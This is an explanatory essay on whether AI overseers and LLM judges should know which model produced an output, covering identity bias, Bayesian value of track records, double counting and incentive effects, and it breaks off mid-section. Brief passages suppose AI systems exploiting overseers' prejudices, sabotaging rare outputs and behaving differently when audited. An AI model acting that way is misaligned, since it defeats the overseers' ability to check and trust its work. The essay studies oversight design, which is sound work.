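# Whether AI overseers should know which model produced an output: blind evaluation and the use of track records

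## What an overseer can be told about a source

An *overseer* is a person or AI system that examines what an AI system produces and decides whether to accept it, reward it or send it back. The *source* is whatever produced the output, which may be a model, a saved version of a model, an agent or a participant in a debate. In *blind evaluation*, the overseer judges an output without knowing its source. In *source-aware evaluation*, the overseer knows the source, its past performance or both. There are good arguments for each approach, because knowing the source can make a judgment more accurate but can also bias it.

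Suppose a developer is training a model to write research summaries. The model has searched the medical literature on a treatment and written an eight-page summary, which a second model must approve or reject. Nobody has a correct answer to check it against. The developer knows which saved version of the first model wrote the summary, and could tell the second model by adding one line to its instructions.

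*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collects 866 machine-written research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Such reports have no gold standard, and training requires so many verdicts that paying experts for all of them would be prohibitively expensive. Most benchmarks for these reports therefore rely on an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or compares outputs. The practice is common enough to have its own survey, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines the judge as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. Under that definition, a line about who wrote a report is part of the context, and nothing in the definition keeps it separate from the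 report when the judge computes its verdict.

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of the model that wrote the output. Developers save checkpoints at points during training, as Dataconomy's *Machine learning checkpointing* (2025) describes, and can run each one as a separate model. Two checkpoints from the same week may write in a similar style but differ in how often they invent citations.

### Why the question matters most where nobody can check

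The source of an output hardly matters when the overseer has an answer key. If the key gives 391 as the product of 17 and 23, an output of 391 is right regardless of which model produced it.

The research summary is another matter. A judge can see whether it hangs together and whether its conclusion follows from the studies it reports, and perhaps it can open a few of the citations. It cannot see the trial that the writer left out. A summary that omits an unfavourable trial reads just as well as one that had no such trial to omit. So the text settles only part of the question, and expectations about the writer have more room to settle the rest. Those expectations may come from measurement, say an audit in which one in five of this checkpoint's summaries left out contrary findings. Then the judge has gained something that no amount of rereading would supply. Or they may come from the bare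 fact that the writer belongs to a rival company's model family. Then the judge is worse off, and the page holds nothing strong enough to correct it. (How far a sound expectation should move the verdict is a question for probability theory.)

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, make a similar argument about a model that takes advice from other models. The model may be unable to check an answer because the supporting documents are missing, or its check may be unreliable because judging the answer is as hard as producing it. In either case, the quality of its decision depends on which adviser it trusts.

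One difficulty with this argument is that track records are hardest to build in much the same tasks where they would help most. A record exists only if somebody has checked whether at least some earlier outputs were right. Feng and colleagues' system learns from correctness labels that arrive after each decision. The developer in the example, by contrast, would have to pay experts to audit a sample of summaries, or rely on the checkpoint's results in similar tasks that do have answer keys.

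An overseer short of evidence can also try to get more, which is the aim of much work on *scalable oversight*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. The difficulty starts before AI systems surpass humans, because even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output of an autonomous agent directly, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

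*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a motive to expose the other's errors. For a long output, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, the debaters would reveal only small parts of their answers, and the judge would never have to read the whole. In the formal game, each debate is independent, and the judge sees the question, the answers and the statements but has no information about who the debaters are. The design is therefore blind, but an overseer could add, for example, that one debater made false statements in three of its last forty debates.

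*Multi-agent debate* has a confusingly similar name but usually no separate judge. The usual reference is *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the general procedure. Several models first answer a question independently. In each later round, every model reads its assigned peers' answers from the previous round, usually along with its own, and answers again. A majority vote after the last round decides the result. Every participant is therefore both an overseer and a source. The standard prompt gives each model information about sources by labeling earlier answers as its own or a peer's.

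### From no information to a full history

Between blindness and full disclosure lie several intermediate arrangements. For the research summary they might look like this:

| What the judge receives | The line beside the summary | Does it identify the source? | Does it convey a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | None | No | No |
| Self/other label | "You wrote this" or "Another model wrote this" | Only as self or not self | No |
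| Stable pseudonym | "Source K7 wrote this" | No | Only if the judge has access to K7's earlier results |
| Error rate without a name | "Auditors found serious errors in 18% of this source's summaries" | No | Yes |
| Model name | "Checkpoint 41,000 of model M wrote this" | Yes | Only what the judge already associates with M |
| Name with full history | The name, the error rate and past summaries with the auditors' findings | Yes | Yes |

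Full blindness is easy to attempt by removing names, but an answer's style may still reveal which model wrote it. In the LLM Council, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that VentureBeat described, four models answer a user's question and then evaluate one another's answers with the names removed.

A *source label* is any statement to the judge, true or false, about who produced an output. The simplest labels distinguish only self from other. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model", sometimes falsely. They left out real names because a Claude model that gives a higher score to work under the name Claude may be favouring itself or may be responding to Claude's general reputation, and using a real name doesn't separate the two effects. Labels can also give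 a category instead of an individual. *The Silent Judge* (2025), for example, marks answers as coming from a human, an LLM, an expert or an unknown author.

A *stable pseudonym* is a fixed code that links all the outputs of one source without revealing which model it is. The code helps only if the overseer can remember or look up the source's earlier work. An LLM judge that sees "K7" once, in a fresh conversation, learns nothing from the code, so its evaluation is effectively blind. A human reviewer who has read thirty of K7's summaries can draw on that experience, and a judge with access to a database of earlier verdicts can look up those on K7.

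An overseer can be given a source's error rate directly, without having to build up a record of the source's past work. Some systems supply this kind of information without putting any words in the prompt. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a method for models that consult other models, keeps a numerical estimate of each adviser's reliability and uses it to adjust how much attention the consulting model gives to each answer.

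Researchers who study how model names affect judges usually keep the outputs fixed and vary the label. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ran a medical judging task with the generating models' names hidden and then with them visible. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) also used false names, so the judges saw ChatGPT's text labeled as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's, and Claude's as ChatGPT's.

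The most detailed information a judge can get about a source is its full history. In an experiment in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a model reads the history of its interactions with two peers, along with their current answers. One peer has always been right and the other always wrong, and the model has to work out from the history which one to believe. A history is harder to interpret than a percentage, but the judge can learn more from it. A judge who knows only that a source has an error rate of 18% can't tell whether it invents citations or leaves out inconvenient trials, and would want to look for different things in each case.

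### A name without a record, and a record without a name

Two things vary in the table: how precisely the judge can identify the source, and how much the judge knows about the source's performance. Its entries therefore don't quite form a single scale. A *track record* is a source's measured past performance, such as its error rate on similar tasks. The tasks need to be similar because performance can differ between kinds of task. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that is reliable in mathematical reasoning but fails at answering questions from retrieved documents, so a single overall figure could mislead a judge about both.

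*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for AI agents that deal with strangers, separates an agent's identity from its track record. It proposes an Identity Registry, which gives each agent a number and points to a description of it, and a Reputation Registry, where clients leave feedback on its work. A newly registered agent has an entry in the Identity Registry but no feedback.

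Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gives a clear example of judges being told a source's name but not its track record. He gave LLM judges the same documents under different filenames, including "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md", and asked them to grade the writing quality. The filename carries no information about how well Claude or Sergey has written before. An LLM judge's training text probably included opinions about well-known models, but nobody has tested a reputation formed that way against the task at hand.

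The best example of a record without a name is Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. Developers can also submit unreleased models. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, each gets an anonymous label and collects votes until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The model then has a detailed record, although the public knows it only by a codename.

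Looking up such a record by name can lead an overseer to the wrong model. When a developer wants an early listing on the leaderboard, Arena requires it to confirm in writing that the model under test is identical to the one it intends to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can evaluate the model again. The model behind a name can also change after release. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, warned against building on OpenAI's alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" because the model behind it tended to change without warning. An overseer who looked up last month's error rate under that alias could have been reading about a different model. The record applies to a particular set of weights, and arguably to the tools and instructions used with them.

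### What source information is for, and the harm it can do

People who want overseers to have source information have three uses in mind. One is better priors, or starting estimates. An overseer who knows a source's *base rate*, the share of its outputs that are flawed, can start from that rate before reading a particular output. They hope this makes the overseer better *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the outputs that a calibrated overseer gives an 80% chance of being sound turn out to be sound.

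Knowing which outputs share a source also helps an overseer trace recurring failures. One summary that omits a trial looks like an accident, but twelve from the same checkpoint suggest a defect in its training. An overseer can see that pattern only if it can tell that the summaries came from the same checkpoint, and a pseudonym is enough for that. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent identifiers for individual running copies of an agent as well as for models, together with logs detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct the events that led to a failure. Identifying the checkpoint is enough to track an error rate, since its copies share their weights and so, other things equal, have the same rate. An investigator who wants to know which copy deleted a file needs to tell the copies apart. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier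 makes it possible to intervene against the particular agent that is causing harm.

The remaining use is accountability. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that unique identifiers can link an action to an agent and, through it, to the user, developer and deployer. After an incident, investigators have to determine "which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The same report judged it too early to tell whether the identity schemes then under development would work at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes "traceable identity" one of its principles for agents and asks deployers to renew an agent's credentials when its underlying model changes.

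These uses do not all require the same disclosure. For tracing and accountability, it is enough to log which source produced each output, and the judge need not see the log before reaching a verdict. Only the use of priors requires giving the judge information before the decision, namely the source's track record, with or without its name. *Staged disclosure* is a compromise in which the overseer records a blind judgment, then learns the source and logs any revision.

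The main harm is *identity bias*, in which the source label changes a judgment in a way the source's reliability does not justify. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Human overseers also have prejudices, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* warns that advanced systems may learn to exploit them.

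*The Silent Judge* holds judges to a stricter standard. It says a faithful judge bases the verdict only on the intrinsic qualities of the responses, and it treats any consistent change in verdicts when the responses are labeled with their source as a sign of reliance on shortcuts. A judge who makes any use of an 18% error rate fails this standard. Whether the standard is too strict depends on what the judge has to decide. It seems right for deciding which of two essays is better written, because everything relevant is in the text. But when the judge must approve or reject a medical summary whose omissions nobody can see, it rules out evidence that bears on the answer.

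Under the looser definition, nobody can measure identity bias from the label's effect alone. Suppose auditors find serious errors in 18% of one checkpoint's summaries and 12% of another's. A judge that reads the same text under each label may be right to be slightly less confident under the weaker checkpoint's label, but it would be wrong to reject everything under that label. By swapping the names on an unchanged text, an experimenter can measure how much the label changed the verdict. To work out how much of that change was bias, the experimenter also needs the two checkpoints' track records, or a task on which those records could not matter.

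## What a track record is worth to a judge, in theory

Suppose a developer has audited two checkpoints of its summary writer and found flaws in 2% of checkpoint A's outputs and 20% of checkpoint B's. An overseer now receives equal numbers of outputs from each, so 11% of them are flawed. It runs an automatic check that flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. The overseer then accepts or rejects each output, losing 3 points if it accepts a flawed one and 1 point if it rejects a sound one.

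If an output has a chance *q* of being flawed, accepting it costs 3*q* on average and rejecting it costs 1 − *q*. Rejection is cheaper once *q* is above 25%, so the overseer needs to work out *q*. Bayes' rule does this, and in its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of a flaw after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a flaw are the chance that the output is flawed divided by the chance that it is sound. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the output is flawed divided by the probability of seeing it if the output is sound. The ratio is 80% over 10%, or 8, for an alarm and 20% over 90%, or about 0.22, for silence. The track record supplies the odds before the evidence. An output from B starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and an alarm multiplies them by 8 to give 2, which is a 67% chance of a flaw.

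| What the overseer knows about the source | Chance of a flaw before the check | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is A | 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| It is B | 20% | 67% | 5% |
| Nothing | 11% | 50% | 3% |

A blind overseer should reject an output when the alarm sounds and accept it otherwise. Its average loss per output is then 0.066 from missed flaws and 0.089 from wrong rejections, for a total of 0.155. An overseer who knows the source should treat B's outputs the same way but accept everything from A, because even after an alarm, an output from A has only a 14% chance of being flawed. The average loss is then 0.06 per output from A and 0.20 per output from B, or 0.13 overall.

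So the record reduces the loss by 0.025 per output, about a sixth of the blind overseer's loss, entirely because the source-aware overseer ignores alarms about A. It lets through more flawed outputs than the blind overseer (3% of all outputs against 2.2%) but rejects fewer sound ones (4% against 8.9%). A developer who dislikes that trade probably thinks a missed flaw should count as a loss of more than 3.

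Under the same assumptions, following the alarm is the best rule for any source whose base rate is between 4% and 60%. Below 4% the overseer should accept everything, and above 60% it should reject everything. A's record is useful because A's base rate, 2%, is below this range. B's record doesn't change what the overseer should do, and a more precise estimate of B's base rate wouldn't either.

### Why free information should not hurt

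I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information cannot lower the expected payoff of a decision-maker who uses it correctly. Skyrms explains the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* by showing that deciding with the information differs from deciding without it only in the order of two steps. Someone who decides without looking adds up each act's payoffs over all the possible results and then picks the best act. Someone who looks first picks the best act for each result and then adds up the payoffs. The second total can't be smaller, because a person who looks first can still pick the same act every time.

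Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can set a different tax regime in each state can do at least as well as one that must set a single regime nationwide, because it can always choose the same regime everywhere. Similarly, the source-aware overseer could treat A and B alike, with a loss of 0.155, and it departs from that rule only where a different one lowers the loss.

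Others saw this before Good. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper.

By the theorem, the gain is never negative, but it is zero when the overseer would act the same way whatever the record showed, even if the record is very informative. Suppose a missed flaw counts as a loss of 10 instead of 3, with everything else as before. The overseer should then reject any output with more than a 9% chance of a flaw. After an alarm, that means rejecting an output from A (14%), from B (67%) or from an unknown source (50%). After silence, it means accepting all three. The overseer who sees the record and the one who doesn't both have an expected loss of 0.309 per output, so the record is worth nothing, although B still fails ten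 times as often as A. When the record should not change any decision, showing it to the overseer can only do harm.

Good's result concerns a given decision with given losses. Blackwell, in the earlier *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), asked when one kind of information is better than another for every decision. He called one experiment more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. He proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second experiment's result from the first's by discarding part of it or adding noise. An overseer who sees both the source and the alarm can reproduce the blind overseer's evidence by ignoring the source, so source-aware evaluation is more informative whatever the losses.

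Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two possible states, such as flawed and sound. These results help compare arrangements between blindness and full disclosure. A named history is at least as informative as an anonymous error rate, because the overseer can calculate the rate from the history and ignore the name. But a bare model name and an anonymous error rate may each provide information that the other lacks. If so, the name is better for some decisions and the rate is better for others.

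### Where the guarantee fails

Good's theorem rests on assumptions that an overseer can easily violate, including that looking at the evidence has no cost. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money. Reading a one-line error rate costs almost nothing, but reading forty pages of past verdicts costs more, and in the example it is worthwhile only if the cost is below 0.025 units per output.

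Looking must also not change the thing being judged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. A source that knows its reputation will count may change how it works, so the error rate the overseer looks up may no longer be accurate once looking it up becomes a practice.

The theorem also takes for granted that people can tell what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. A glance narrows the position to three neighbours, say 51, 52 and 53, with the true position in the middle. Two of the three are odd whenever the truth is even, and two are even whenever the truth is odd. Anyone who bets on odd or even after glancing therefore bets on the wrong one, and would have done better not to look. (Some philosophers deny that evidence can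 work like this.)

*The Value of Biased Information* (Das, 2023) gives a simpler case. A person is 99% sure that a wall is red, but it might be a white wall under red light. The wall will look red either way, so if the person takes the look as proof, they will end up certain that it is red, whatever its colour. A judge makes the same mistake if it takes the label "checkpoint A" as proof that A produced the output, when somebody could have put that label on B's output.

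Good's theorem assumes that the overseer has an exact probability for everything, but real overseers often have only a range. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under plausible rules for acting on them. If an overseer can say only that a new checkpoint fails between 1% and 10% of the time, that range includes 4%, so it doesn't settle whether to heed the alarm. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of an act depends partly on what the act is a sign of.

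For AI judges, the assumption most in doubt is that the overseer uses the information correctly. Skyrms explicitly requires the decision-maker to update by Bayes' rule, to then choose the best act, and to know in advance that it will do both. A judge with an identity bias does not update by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the overseer in this example wrongly treats a share *p* of B's outputs as if they were A's, perhaps because B has a prestigious name. It then accepts those outputs even after an alarm, and its average loss on each is 0.60 instead of the 0.20 it would have under the correct rule. Half of all outputs come from B, so the average loss per output is 0.13 + 0.2*p*, which reaches the blind overseer's 0.155 at *p* = 12.5%. If the overseer makes this mistake with more than one in eight of B's outputs, it would do better not to know the source.

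The opposite confusion does much less harm. An overseer who treats every one of A's outputs as if it were B's is back to following the alarm, with an average loss of 0.155. Excessive suspicion of B can do more harm. Rejecting an output from B regardless of the alarm carries an average loss of 0.80, so doing this to a share *r* of B's outputs brings the total to 0.13 + 0.3*r*, and the advantage over following the alarm is gone when *r* reaches about 8%.

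*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that information can harm anyone who overreacts to it. People overreact when their beliefs move further from the starting point than Bayes' rule allows, and underreact when their beliefs don't move far enough. In Whitmeyer's example, a bet wins 20 or loses 30, so it is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The chance starts at 50%. Good news should raise it to 56%, but an overreacting person raises it to 62.5%, takes the bet and loses 1.9 on average. Without the news, the same person would have declined the bet. For anyone who overreacts, there is no limit to how large the loss from information can be across different decisions.

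Underreaction is safer. Whitmeyer, drawing on earlier work by other economists, notes that a person whose beliefs stop somewhere between the starting point and the correct answer can never do worse with information than without it. In the example, an overseer who hears that the source is A and moves only halfway, from 11% to 6.5%, will still reject after an alarm, so knowing the source neither helps nor hurts. The overseer would have to move nearly four-fifths of the way before the record helped.

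That is a reason to tell a judge to rely on the record lightly, but a person who underreacts can do worse with detailed information than with coarse information. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the same bet brings such a person 5 units on average with a two-way signal and about 4.6 with a more informative three-way signal, because the person ignores middling news that was good enough to act on. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort beliefs in a consistent way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information is never worse and is sometimes better. A judge that underreacts may therefore do better with a plain error rate than with a full history.

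### Counting the record twice

Everything so far concerns one overseer who makes the final decision. In practice, an LLM judge often scores an output, and a person or a program then decides what to do with the score. If the judge and the decision-maker both factor in the model's track record, the record is counted twice.

Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, imagines a forensic examiner who can't decide whether a smudged fingerprint matches a suspect's, then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object and reports a match. The confession makes the report more likely to be true, because confessions are usually reliable. But the jury also hears about the confession, treats the match as independent evidence, and gives the two together more weight than they deserve. Thompson uses the term "criminalist's paradox"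 for the way examiners can increase the court's risk of error by using such facts to make their own reports more accurate.

Double counting can do a lot of damage in the checkpoint example. Suppose a missed flaw counts as a loss of 10. Compared with an unknown source, B's record doubles the odds of a flaw and A's record divides them by six. The judge works these factors into its scores, but the decision program treats the scores as if they reflected only the check, and applies the record again. After an alarm about A, it calculates a 2.6% chance of a flaw instead of 14%, and accepts. After silence about B, it calculates 10% instead of 5%, and rejects. It now accepts everything from A and rejects everything from B, whether or not there is an alarm. The loss per output rises from 0.309 to 0.50, in a case where using the record correctly would have made no difference.

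The remedy is to divide the work. *Forensic identification* (2012) describes a practice in which the forensic laboratory assesses the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court. Treating a fact as background rather than evidence changes the likelihood ratio but not the final odds, provided the fact is counted only once. So a blind judge can report how strongly the text suggests a flaw, and whoever decides can multiply that by the prior odds from the model's track record. Alternatively, a judge who knows the record can report a final probability, as long as nobody applies the record again.

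The principle of total evidence, which is the subject of Good's paper, requires anyone who draws an inference to use all the relevant evidence available. In *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) use the paradox to argue that the principle fails for an examiner who follows a well-defined procedure and whose result feeds into somebody else's inference. They argue that the examiner should use only what the procedure is designed to take in, while the judge in the case should still consider everything. This seems right for oversight as well, and it doesn't really conflict with Good, whose theorem is about a person who both looks at the evidence and makes the decision.

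Some facts about the source, however, help the judge read the evidence itself. Thompson would tell a fingerprint examiner what kind of surface the print came from, and knowing a source's usual faults can help a judge in the same way. If that knowledge raised the share of B's flaws that the overseer catches from 80% to 90%, with no more false alarms, it would save 0.03 per output, more than the 0.025 saved by the error rates in the original example. But it is hard to give the judge this help without also making it more likely to see flaws that aren't there. If the overseer flagged 20% of B's sound outputs instead of 10%, with the catch rate still at 80%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 8 to 4.

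Accuracy alone can't show whether a judge read the output well or relied on the track record. In the example, 89% of outputs are sound, so a judge that approves everything unread is right 89% of the time, while a blind overseer who follows the alarm is right 88.9% of the time. The same problem arises in medicine. Thompson cites studies in which specialists read tests worse when they knew the patient's history. But Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* covers a review in which radiologists did better with the history in 15 of 22 studies and worse in one. Some of that improvement may come from the history itself, which the treating doctor already has. A better test, proposed in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, is to compare the accuracy of the history combined with a blind reading against that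 of the history combined with an informed reading. Developers could test an LLM judge in the same way.

### Old records and short records

Good's theorem shows only that decision-makers can expect a gain according to their own beliefs. An overseer who relies on an out-of-date track record can reason perfectly and still do worse than without it.

Suppose the developer updates A without telling the overseer, as OpenAI did with the model behind the alias that Willison warned about. The overseer keeps accepting everything from A, which is still the best rule if the new version's error rate is below 4%. Above 4%, which is double A's old rate, the overseer would do better to follow the alarm. If the new version is as bad as B, the overseer's loss on each of its outputs is 0.40 higher than a blind overseer's. The old record had reduced the loss by only 0.05 on each output from A, so one week of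 the new version cancels eight weeks of gains. The blind overseer is far less exposed to such a change, because its rule stays correct as long as the average error rate is between 4% and 60%.

A record can also be current but too short. The usual guide for a source that has never failed is the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, for *n* above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works because a source with failure rate *r* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to 5% when *r* is 3/*n*.

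To show with this confidence that a source's error rate is below 4%, auditors would therefore need 75 outputs in a row without a flaw. Source A would pass that test only about 22% of the time, even though its error rate is 2%.

Using the upper limit as an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that upper limits chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations. For example, a new checkpoint with 40 clean audits has an upper limit of 7.5%, and an overseer who treats that as the error rate will act on every alarm. But if all error rates were equally likely before the audits, the chance that the next output is flawed is 1 in 42, or 2.4%, and ignoring the alarms has the lower expected loss. An overseer who wants to be more careful should give missed flaws more weight in the decision, not raise the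 estimate.

The rule can also make comparisons misleading. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that it is awkward to use alongside sources that have failed at least once, and that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. A checkpoint with six flaws in 100 audits has an estimated error rate of 6%, so it looks safer than the one that has never failed, whose upper limit is 7.5%.

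With very short records, supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting advice. After 20 clean audits, assuming that all error rates are equally likely gives a 4.5% chance of a flaw in the next output, which is above the 4% threshold. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 2.4%, which is below it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever else is known about the source instead. If a developer knows that half of its earlier checkpoints resembled A and the other half resembled B, 30 clean audits make the odds about 440 to 1 that the new checkpoint is like A.

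Even a long track record is weaker evidence about a particular output than about the model in general. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a person with a past conviction, assuming that 1% of the population has one. The conviction has a likelihood ratio of 74 for the hypothesis that the person committed some burglary, but only 40 for the hypothesis that they committed a particular one. Likewise, a model's history of inventing citations is stronger evidence that it will invent more somewhere than that it invented one in a given summary.

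A clean record is weak evidence that a source is free of rare, serious failures. A source that sabotages one output in 10,000 would get through 1,000 audits without a failure about 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, auditors would need about 30,000 clean outputs, all from the same version of the model. The audited outputs would also have to resemble the rest, which they may not if the source can tell an audit from ordinary use.

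## How blind and informed judging change the incentives of those judged

In the checkpoint example, 2% of A's outputs are flawed however the overseer treats them. People usually change their behavior in response to how they are judged. A writer whose editor accepts everything she sends has less reason to check her citations, and so does a writer whose editor rejects everything. Good's theorem assumes there are no such effects, but economists have worked out some of their consequences.

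### An evaluator who cannot promise to be strict

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, model an evaluator and agents of differing ability. The steps are:

1. The evaluator chooses between informed review, in which she can observe the agent's ability, and blind review, in which she can't.
2. The agent decides how much effort to put into a project.
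3. The evaluator sees a noisy, subjective signal of the project's quality and accepts or rejects it.

The agent wants acceptance and the evaluator wants good projects. The evaluator cannot commit in advance to an acceptance standard, so when a project arrives she does whatever looks best at that moment. She can decide beforehand only whether she will know who made it.

An evaluator's standard both selects good projects and gives the agent a reason to make the project good. By the time a project arrives, the agent has already spent the effort, so the evaluator considers only selection. An able agent's project is probably good, so an informed evaluator will accept it on a mediocre signal. The agent can anticipate this and has less reason to make the project good. Taylor and Yildirim find that, compared with the ideal standard, informed review is too lenient with high-ability agents and too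 stringent with low-ability ones. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard, which often gives better incentives but discards information that would help select projects.

To illustrate this effect with the earlier example, suppose that A and B are human writers whose error rates are 2% and 20% when they take care, and 30% and 50% when they don't. Taking care is worth the effort to a writer only if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 10 percentage points. The overseer's losses and the automatic check stay the same.

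A blind overseer follows the alarm whatever the writers do, because their average error rate stays between 4% and 60%. It therefore accepts 90% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones. Taking care lowers A's chance of a flaw by 28 percentage points and raises its chance of acceptance by 0.7 times that, or 19.6 points, which is worth nearly twice the effort. Care raises B's chance of acceptance by 21 points. Both therefore take care, and the average loss is 0.155 per output, as before.

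If an informed overseer expected A to take care, it would ignore alarms about A, so A would gain nothing from care and would stop bothering. If the overseer expected carelessness, it would heed every alarm, and A would again benefit from taking care. The only stable outcome lies in between. A is careless about one time in fourteen, which brings its error rate to 4%, the point at which heeding and ignoring an alarm give the overseer the same average loss. The overseer ignores about half of the alarms about A. Its loss on A's outputs is 0.12, against 0.11 for the blind overseer, and its overall loss is 0.16. Knowing the source cut the loss from 0.155 to 0.13 when error rates were fixed, but once the writers respond, it leaves the overseer slightly worse off than not knowing.

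An overseer that could make a binding promise would do better than both. It would know the source and promise to act on just over half of the alarms about A, which is enough to keep A careful. Its loss would be about 0.143. Such a promise is hard to keep, since 86% of the outputs it rejects from A on those alarms would be sound. Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, notes the same feature in Taylor and Yildirim's ideal case, where keeping up effort requires the evaluator to sometimes reject work she knows to be good.

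An informed overseer's excessive strictness with a weak writer can perpetuate itself. Suppose writer C has an error rate of 50% with care and 70% without. If the overseer expects C to take no care, it rejects everything from C, so C has no reason to take care and the expectation comes true. If the overseer expects care, it follows the alarm, rejecting only the outputs that trigger it. Care then raises C's chance of acceptance by 14 percentage points, so C takes care and this expectation comes true too. A blind overseer that receives equal numbers of outputs from A and C follows the alarm whatever it expects of C, so C takes care.

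### What tips the balance

Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator prefers blind review when most agents are able, when agents value acceptance highly, or when the signal of quality is precise. She prefers informed review in the opposite conditions.

Droege's explanation for the role of ability is that selection matters less than effort when most of the pool is able, and more when most of it is weak. Suppose A shares the pool with a writer D, 70% of whose outputs are flawed whether or not D takes care. An informed overseer rejects everything from D, at an average loss of 0.30, while a blind one follows the alarm and loses 0.45. Blindness then lowers the loss by 0.01 on each output from A and raises it by 0.15 on each from D, so it lowers the overall loss only if more than 15 in 16 outputs come from A.

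The value of acceptance matters because blind judging helps only with agents whom the prospect of acceptance can motivate. If the burden of taking care were greater than 19.6% of the value of an acceptance to A, A would be careless whether judging was blind or informed, and blind judging would lose information without any benefit.

When a check is precise, knowing the agent's identity adds little. If the check flagged 99% of flawed outputs and 1% of sound ones, the overseer should follow it for any source with an error rate between about 0.3% and 97%. Few sources fall outside that range, so hiding their names would add almost nothing to the overseer's losses. But checks on research can be very weak. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, describe a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16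 corrected ones. The samples are small, but taken at face value they give a flag a likelihood ratio of 1.1. With the same losses as before, an overseer should follow such a check only for sources with error rates between about 23% and 29%. For any other source the overseer should decide by track record, and hiding it would add substantially to the overseer's losses.

### When the evaluator is biased

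Taylor and Yildirim assume an unprejudiced evaluator, whereas Droege models an orchestra's evaluator who dislikes hiring women to a degree β, which runs from 0 to 2 and is known to the applicants. Applicants have low or high ability and choose low or high effort. High effort is easier for those with high ability. In an informed audition, the evaluator learns the applicant's ability and gender. In a blind audition, he hears only the performance. In both, he can reject the applicant and hire a substitute of unknown quality.

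With no bias, an informed audition works well. High effort raises an able applicant's chance of getting the job from 50% to 100%, and applicants of low ability stay away. At the greatest bias, high effort raises an able woman's chance only from 25% to 50%, while an able man already has a 75% chance without it and reaches 100% with it. Both gain half as much from high effort as they would without bias, and neither makes that effort once the bias parameter β passes 1.2.

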